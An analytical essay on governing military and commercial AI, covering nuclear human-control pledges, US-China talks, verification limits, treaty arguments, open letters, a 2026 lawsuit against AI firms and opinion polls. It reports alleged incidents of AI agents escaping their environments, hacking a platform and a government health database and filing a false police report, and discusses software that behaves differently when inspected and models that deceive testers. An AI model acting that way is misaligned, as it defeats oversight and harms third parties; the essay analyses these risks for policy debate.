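### Pledges on nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The United States asked other states to promise the same in the first version of its declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but left this out of the final version that November.

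On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment is political and has no means of enforcement, but it was the first time the two governments had stated it together. It covers less than the 2022 promise because it does not mention AI that informs the decision.

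In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The First Committee adopted it with 115 states in favour and eight against, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. The United States and other nuclear-armed states were among the eight. A government that accepts human control of launches may still vote against such a resolution because it does not want countries without nuclear weapons to tell it how to run its warning systems. But a state that resists even a non-binding text would be unlikely to accept inspections.

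### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have held several high-level talks on AI since their meeting in Lima, but little of what their leaders reportedly agreed is in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue between the two governments and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

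Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, quoted by Thorbecke, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

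If Bessent's version is accurate, the agreement is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional weapons, but it is much vaguer. "Involved" could describe an officer who studies a target for an hour or one who approves a whole list in a minute, so two armies could both claim to comply while doing very different things. A spoken agreement can still be useful because officials in the new dialogue can ask each other what it means, but until they write down an answer, neither side can show that the other has broken it.

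### What an inspector can check

Arms control has worked best when inspectors had something to measure. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range ground-launched missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts told the two missiles apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Both sides could check the instrument, and the Soviet Union could not quickly convert an SS-25 into an SS-20.

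Inspectors cannot verify limits on military AI software by counting weapons. If a treaty allowed attack drones but forbade them to choose their own targets, inspectors could count the drones but could not see which ones a software update had enabled to choose targets without an operator.

The inspector could test the software, but if it breaks the rule in 1 of every 1,000 situations, the inspector needs about 3,000 randomly chosen tests for a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95). The inspector would have to repeat the tests after each update. The owner could also write software that behaves differently when it detects an inspection. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, which ran cleaner during official emissions tests than on the road, until the company admitted it in 2015. American researchers had helped expose the deception by testing the cars on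 ordinary roads, but a foreign inspector cannot follow a drone into battle to see how its software behaves there.

A digital fingerprint would help a little. It is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the code. An inspector could record the code for an approved version of the software and check for it on later visits. But the army could keep a forbidden version elsewhere and install it after the inspector left. The army would also have legitimate reasons to change the software, since a drone that cannot adapt to new jamming soon becomes useless.

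Researchers may one day be able to inspect a neural network's internal workings well enough to settle such questions. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, judge that these methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence all experts would accept. They want AI researchers to take a leading role in developing the methods with arms control specialists. They also suggest that it may be too early for formal limits on AI, partly because the technology could change while diplomats negotiate.

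Nuclear arms control, the model for proposed agreements on military AI, has itself weakened. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Even when physical inspection makes an agreement easier to trust, states may not want one.

### Proposed checks and their weak points

The advocacy group Article 36 wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The rule is simple, and investigators could sometimes detect a breach from the wreckage and the victims. It would work best for weapons whose hardware limits what they can target. A drone that can only home in on radar signals cannot easily target a person, but a drone with a camera may need only new software to switch from tanks to soldiers.

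A weapon could record who approved each attack, when, and what they saw. To guard against later tampering, an army could give a neutral body the digital fingerprint of each day's records without handing over the records themselves. After a disputed strike, the army would open the relevant file, and the body would check whether anyone had altered it. The fingerprint cannot show that the records were honest or complete to begin with, and a record of an officer pressing "approve" does not show that the officer thought about the decision.

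States could set up a hotline for military AI incidents, like the direct line Washington and Moscow created in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. One navy could use it to tell another that an uncrewed boat had malfunctioned. A hotline is cheap and needs no inspectors, but it works only if the other side answers and believes the caller. China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Even if the call is answered, a true report of a malfunction might not be believed, because an attacker might make the same claim.

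States could verify limits on military AI by monitoring computing hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to count than copies of a file. They could declare their large data centres, track chip sales, and let inspectors check whether a centre was training a larger model than agreed. This might work for a limit on superintelligence, but it would do little about attack drones, whose small models can run on a single commercial processor. Better algorithms would also make any fixed limit less effective, and both firms and armies would resist giving foreign inspectors access to their computers.

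Regulators have similar tools for commercial AI, and they can also compel companies to cooperate. Cloud companies keep records of who rents their chips. The European Union can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, order it to withdraw the model, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A state that catches another state cheating can complain, impose sanctions or leave the agreement. If the cheating state is a great power, those responses may harm the accuser nearly as much as the cheater.

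States spy on each other, which gives them one advantage over commercial regulators. Satellites, intercepted messages and captured drones can reveal a programme that is closed to inspectors. But this intelligence is hard to use as evidence, because a government that publishes it may lose the source.

Given these limits, Fujimoto and Benz favour confidence-building measures, in which states share information without accepting a cap on their weapons. In September the American delegation in Geneva also proposed voluntary exchanges on how armies apply the law of war to autonomous weapons. Rivals could start with such exchanges, for example by describing how they test a weapon after an update. Each side would have to trust the other's description, so the exchanges would guard against honest mistakes better than against deliberate cheating.

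### The arguments over a new treaty

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. On this view, an army that bombs a school without proper checks has broken the law whether a person or a program picked the building. Russia told the Geneva meeting in September that it saw no convincing reason for extra restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. American officials likewise reject fixed thresholds for human control that could constrain operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The American position predates Trump, as the Biden administration also preferred a "non-binding code of conduct", Truthout reported.

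Opponents also think a treaty could lead to more deaths. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) argues that the technology can help armies comply with the law of war, and Russia now makes the same claim. India adds that states face different security conditions and that rules should not stigmatise a technology with peaceful uses. A country with a large hostile neighbour has more reason than New Zealand to worry about giving up a weapon that the neighbour might keep.

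Supporters reply that existing law was written for people. In den Bosch told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some states see gaps in accountability because the law places duties on states and individuals, not machines. For example, an autonomous drone could kill farmers even though the commander chose a lawful search area, the programmer wrote no unlawful rule, and the testers followed their instructions. The state would still be responsible, but a court may find no individual who committed a crime. A similar gap can arise when an ordinary missile malfunctions. A treaty could narrow the gap by setting specific duties, such as a new test after every update, so that investigators could identify who had neglected one. Austria argues that without common rules each state will interpret the law in its own way.

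The supporters have the better argument about clarity. Saying that the law already applies does not settle how much control is enough, and the American delegation itself said in September that states need more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. The opponents could make a much stronger case on verification than they did in that debate, where neither Russia nor the United States mentioned it. But a ban can have some effect without inspectors. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and no army is known to have made such lasers a regular part of its arsenal.

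States that want a treaty could pursue one without consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to a procedural option under the CCW, and Panama also raised the convention's Article 8, which allows a majority of members to call a conference on a new protocol. States could also go to the UN General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted it by vote days later.

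South Africa, which wants negotiations, and South Korea both warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, because a treaty without the major military powers may not restrain the armies that matter most. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is a mixed precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 states did, and most of them stopped using and producing the mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five states bordering Russia (Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26.

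## How the public debate has treated military and commercial AI

The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons and the campaign to halt the most powerful AI models developed separately. Their best-known texts have different targets, although some people signed texts from both campaigns.

### The campaign against "killer robots"

Human rights groups began the public campaign against fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in a 2012 report and helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the next year. These groups argued mainly from law and human dignity. They doubted that a machine could judge whether an attack was proportionate and asked who would answer for its mistakes.

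AI researchers joined the debate in July 2015, when they presented an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Over 1,000 researchers had signed by the first day, according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). By January 2016, 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots.

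The researchers argued largely from cost. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not need rare materials, so every major power could mass-produce them. The signatories expected these weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. They thought an arms race would be virtually inevitable if one major power pushed ahead. They also wanted to protect their own field, fearing that AI weapons would turn the public against AI in general.

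The letter refers to military powers but doesn't name any firms. The pledge that the Future of Life Institute published in 2018 doesn't name any either. Its 5,218 signatories agreed that a machine should never decide to kill a person.

The forecast about cost has held up well, since both armies in Ukraine now use cheap drones in huge numbers. The forecast about autonomy is harder to judge, because humans still seem to choose most of the targets. More important today, the letter covers only weapons that select and attack targets without a human, and explicitly leaves out drones whose operators make all the targeting decisions. The ban the researchers asked for would therefore not cover software like Lavender or Maven, which recommends targets to an officer, or the strike on the school in Minab.

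### The warnings about frontier models

The other debate began with the worry that people might lose control of a machine much more intelligent than they are. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* popularized the idea in 2014, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it a political issue.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over every job and perhaps replace humanity, and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures, but no leading lab announced such a pause.

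The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause is about laboratories. It names only one developer, OpenAI, and does not mention armies or weapons. The signatories wanted the pause to include "all key actors", which could have covered a military laboratory, but no army was known to be training a model large enough for the pause to apply. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the organisers did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale, so a military could have kept buying and adapting existing models throughout the six months.

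Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement does not mention militaries or companies, and it proposes no specific action.

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, also from the Future of Life Institute, is much more demanding. Its 134,015 signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right.

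The preamble to the 2025 statement mentions companies that aim to build superintelligence, but the demand names no one. It would therefore apply to a secret government project as much as to a firm, making the statement the only one of these texts that clearly covers both. The signatories did not explain how anyone would enforce the demand against a state.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July. According to the plaintiffs, hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI allegedly did not find out for days. Other agents allegedly entered an Australian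 government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own words. They quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also cite Anthropic's warning, in the filing for its share offering, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

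The suit uses a California law on unfair competition, which allows people to sue over unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- putting models into use that could cause a catastrophe
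- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to control

Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The groups also say they had to divert resources from other work, which matters because private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. No court had ruled on the case when these accounts appeared.

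The defendants are all companies, except for the foundation behind OpenAI. The choice of law partly explains this, since a California court could not order the Pentagon to stop developing weapons. But if the plaintiffs got everything they asked for, the Pentagon would lose its main sources of new frontier models. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, all won Pentagon awards in 2025, and Scale AI built Defense Llama on a Meta model.

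### Where the two debates met

The Future of Life Institute has been at the centre of both debates since 2015. In that period it published a page of questions and answers explaining both its letter on autonomous weapons and an earlier letter on AI in general. CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to human survival, noted that two of its founders and its advisers Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell had signed the weapons letter. Musk also signed the 2023 letter. His company SpaceX now supplies the Pentagon and is a defendant in a case in San Francisco.

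Both groups of signatories worried about a race that no participant could safely leave, between armies in 2015 and between AI laboratories in 2023. But opponents of autonomous weapons mostly lobbied diplomats in Geneva and New York, while those who feared superintelligence lobbied companies and national legislatures.

The 2018 protest at Google had already connected a leading AI firm with military targeting, though few people then saw its models as a threat to humanity. The debates fully merged in 2026, when Anthropic, whose founders had long warned about catastrophic risk, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

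### The case that military AI is more dangerous

Those who see military AI as a distinct source of risk argue that weapons are meant to cause harm and that a country with armed rivals cannot easily do without them. In 2015 Peter Asaro, a philosopher and longtime campaigner on the subject, wrote in the Scientific American article *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* that states needed an agreement before autonomous weapons threatened global security.

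Simmons-Edler and colleagues think existing proposals are too vague to enforce, because engineers cannot measure "meaningful human control" or "appropriate" judgment. They would give extra oversight to any military system that meets two conditions. It must depend on machine learning in a way that creates risks specific to AI, such as performing worse in unfamiliar terrain. It must also help select targets or apply force, even if a human makes the final decision.

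This definition and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 cover nearly opposite sets of systems. The directive covers the old radar-hunting Harpy, but not necessarily a model that ranks people for an officer to approve. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would leave out the Harpy, because its behaviour is predictable, and include Lavender. Their definition is better for controlling the risks of AI, but less useful to someone who objects to any machine that kills without a human decision.

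They make five recommendations:

1. Ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, and ban or tightly limit AI that advises on nuclear strategy.
2. Develop international standards for testing AI weapons, through a voluntary group of states that keeps them up to date.
3. Ban "AI generals", meaning systems that give orders to human soldiers.
4. Clarify when AI models, data centres and researchers that serve both civilians and an army become lawful targets.
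5. Have universities and companies state publicly how they keep civilian research separate from military work.

The fourth addresses a danger that few others in the debate discuss. Under the law of war, an enemy may attack a civilian object that makes an effective contribution to military action. A data centre that runs both an office chatbot and a targeting system might therefore be a lawful target, and the people inside might be too.

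The second recommendation is the most practical, because states could agree on tests without revealing how their weapons work. Its weakness is that each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, so other states would have to trust the results. Like the researchers of 2015, Simmons-Edler and colleagues are partly defending their profession. They fear that governments will respond to military AI by restricting what civilian scientists can publish and where they can travel.

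People who consider military AI the greater danger are probably right about which kind is killing more people now. Targeting software has already contributed to deaths on a scale that few commercial products could match. But whether an AI system was built as a weapon is a poor guide to the most harm it could do. A drone that attacks the wrong truck kills the people nearby, whereas a superintelligence that escaped human control could threaten everyone, even if its developers had meant it to do office work. People who disagree about which kind of AI is worse often disagree mainly about how likely such an escape is.

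### The case that commercial AI is more dangerous

The 2023 signatories and the 2026 plaintiffs focus on companies because companies build the strongest models. On this view, a dangerous ability will normally appear first in a company's laboratory and reach armies later. JB Branch of Public Citizen, one of the four plaintiffs, said in a statement that technology companies cannot oppose regulation and then "cry for help when the dangers they helped create come knocking".

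The hacking incidents of 2026 support this argument. The plaintiffs attribute them to commercial models that acted without a human attacker's instructions. Some of these models came from firms that talk about safety more than most. If companies cannot contain their own agents, an army that buys the same models will also fail to contain them.

The number of known incidents is a poor way to compare the two sectors because it partly reflects how open each one is. A hacked company can complain and talk to reporters, and plaintiffs can cite its case in a lawsuit. If an agent escaped its limits on a classified network, the public might never hear of it.

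The claim that armies adopt AI after companies develop it is also only partly true. The Israeli army built Lavender itself, and drone makers train many of their own small models. Regulating only the leading AI companies would miss most of these systems, including some of the deadliest.

### The case against dividing them

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also supply the best evidence for a third view, that the division between military and commercial AI is misleading because the same firms, models and rivalries drive both. They point out that engineers can easily adapt civilian AI advances for military use, and that many researchers do not know their work may end up in a weapon.

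This argument is most convincing for the training of general-purpose models. A firm trains a model such as Gemini once, and both a student and a military staff officer can then use it. If the model has learned to deceive its testers, the flaw affects both users, and a rule on training would protect them both.

Shared technology is a less convincing reason to treat military and commercial AI alike once a model is in use. A student who uses the model can complain in public, but a staff officer usually can't, and many of the laws that protect the student exempt the army. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves ask for separate rules on military AI, so they evidently don't think shared technology makes the distinction useless.

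### The case that talk of catastrophe weakens military safety

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, think the debate about catastrophe has made military AI more dangerous. Their earlier paper with Meredith Whittaker, *Mind the Gap*, argued that attention to hypothetical AI-made weapons distracts governments from present military uses of AI. Their *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* goes further and argues that AI firms and AI safety groups have changed what "safety" means.

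In traditional engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept. Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays below that limit in a particular setting. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that a nuclear power station should expose people to no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers also use a scale of "safety integrity levels" for equipment that protects people, which ranges from equipment that must work at least 90 percent of the times it is needed to equipment that must work more than 99.99 percent of the time.

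Khlaaf and West find nothing like this in the safety policies of AI firms. The firms promise, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but do not define the term or give an acceptable probability. They also rely on general tests of ability, whereas aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. A model may do well on puzzles and still be unfit to translate intercepted Arabic phone calls, a task for which Israeli forces have reportedly used such models when choosing targets.

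Khlaaf and West think this looser meaning of safety may lead officials to approve a military system because its maker has used the right vocabulary. It may also lead politicians to see safety as speculation that they can ignore. Khlaaf and West quote Vice President Vance, who said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future but that building things such as "reliable power plants" would, although power plants are reliable largely because engineers worried about safety.

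Later events give this argument some support. When Defense Secretary Hegseth accepted "imperfect alignment" in January 2026, he did not have to specify how imperfect, because nobody has agreed on a threshold. An order accepting that a system may fail one time in ten would have been harder to sign. Maven reportedly identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in 2024, far below even the lowest safety integrity level. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since that scale is for protective equipment and humans check Maven's results, but with a fixed threshold, officials would at least have had to explain the difference.

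The claim about distraction is weaker. The same institute organised the letters on weapons and on superintelligence, so concern about one evidently does not exclude concern about the other. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, nine months after the letter calling for a pause, and a similar resolution won more votes the next year. These votes show little sign of a loss of attention, though they don't prove that the campaigns helped each other.

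Khlaaf and West also treat AI safety groups and AI firms as if they wanted the same thing. They accuse both of using the fear of extinction and the supposed race with China to speed up military adoption. That may be true of a firm that sells models to the Pentagon, but not of people who signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. In his memo, Hegseth argues for accepting more risk because of the race, not because of extinction, so talk of a race seems to cause most of the harm that Khlaaf and West describe.

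### Would a pause by firms leave armies free to go on?

President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People who share this view often add that a pause by responsible companies would leave AI development to armies, which would continue it in secret.

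The second claim assumes that armies can carry on without the firms. How far this is true depends on the kind of work.

| Military work | Likely effect if AI firms stopped training stronger models |
|---|---|
| Small models for drones and sensors | Little, because specialised makers can train them |
| Software built around existing frontier models | Could continue with the versions the army already has |
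| New abilities in hacking, planning or analysis | Would slow sharply, unless the state took over the researchers and computers |
| A rival's frontier models | None, unless the rival's firms also paused |

The Pentagon has a 30-day deadline for getting new commercial models and was given six months to replace Anthropic's. Both arrangements suggest that it depends heavily on commercial AI firms, since it would need neither if it could easily build its own models.

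A pause might even make military AI safer for a while. Testers now have to start again whenever a supplier sends a new version. If the same model stayed in service for a year or two, testers could find out how it fails on military tasks, and commanders could learn when to distrust it.

The argument against a pause is stronger if governments respond by taking over the work. A state afraid of its rivals could hire the idle researchers and take control of the data centres, and frontier development would continue with more secrecy and fewer outside checks. A pause that binds only firms could encourage this. The 2025 statement, as worded, avoids the problem because its prohibition has no exception for governments.

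If American firms paused alone, Chinese firms could catch up and supply China's military. This concern is serious, but it is a reason to seek a pause that includes China, and it is a weaker objection to measures that take little time, such as better testing before release.

American firms would also face legal trouble if they agreed to pause together. Some company leaders have supported slowing down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition. The companies also face a lawsuit for continuing to develop AI. A company can still pause alone. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report in which OpenAI said it had stopped training its most capable models until it had added safeguards, after Florida asked a court to bar new models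 without outside oversight. A law that applied to every developer would avoid the antitrust problem and not depend on one firm's willingness to fall behind.

### What the public thinks

American polls from autumn 2026 show strong support for slowing AI and little trust in the people who run AI companies. The table combines results from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported.

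| Subject of the question | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | AP-NORC |
| What US AI companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac |
| Independent safety standards for AI companies, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not much or none | Quinnipiac |
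| Greater worry | 52% humans using AI to do harm, 33% autonomous AI agents | Quinnipiac |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped.

In these questions, pollsters did not ask people to compare companies with armies. The 52 percent who worry more about human misuse may be thinking of soldiers, criminals, or governments that spy on their own citizens. One of the best-known surveys on autonomous weapons is now old. Ipsos polled people in 28 countries at the end of 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and 61 percent opposed the use of these weapons in war.

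Americans generally trust their military more than AI executives. In recent years, about six in ten have told Gallup they have a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the armed forces. That may help explain why campaigners find it easier to direct public anger at companies. But people who trust the military as an institution may not trust its software, or want a machine to choose targets.

The polls are also relevant to Trump's argument about China. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Respondents could call both important, so they did not have to choose between them. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned slower development as a drawback. Support might have been lower if it had also mentioned that a rival's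 army might benefit.
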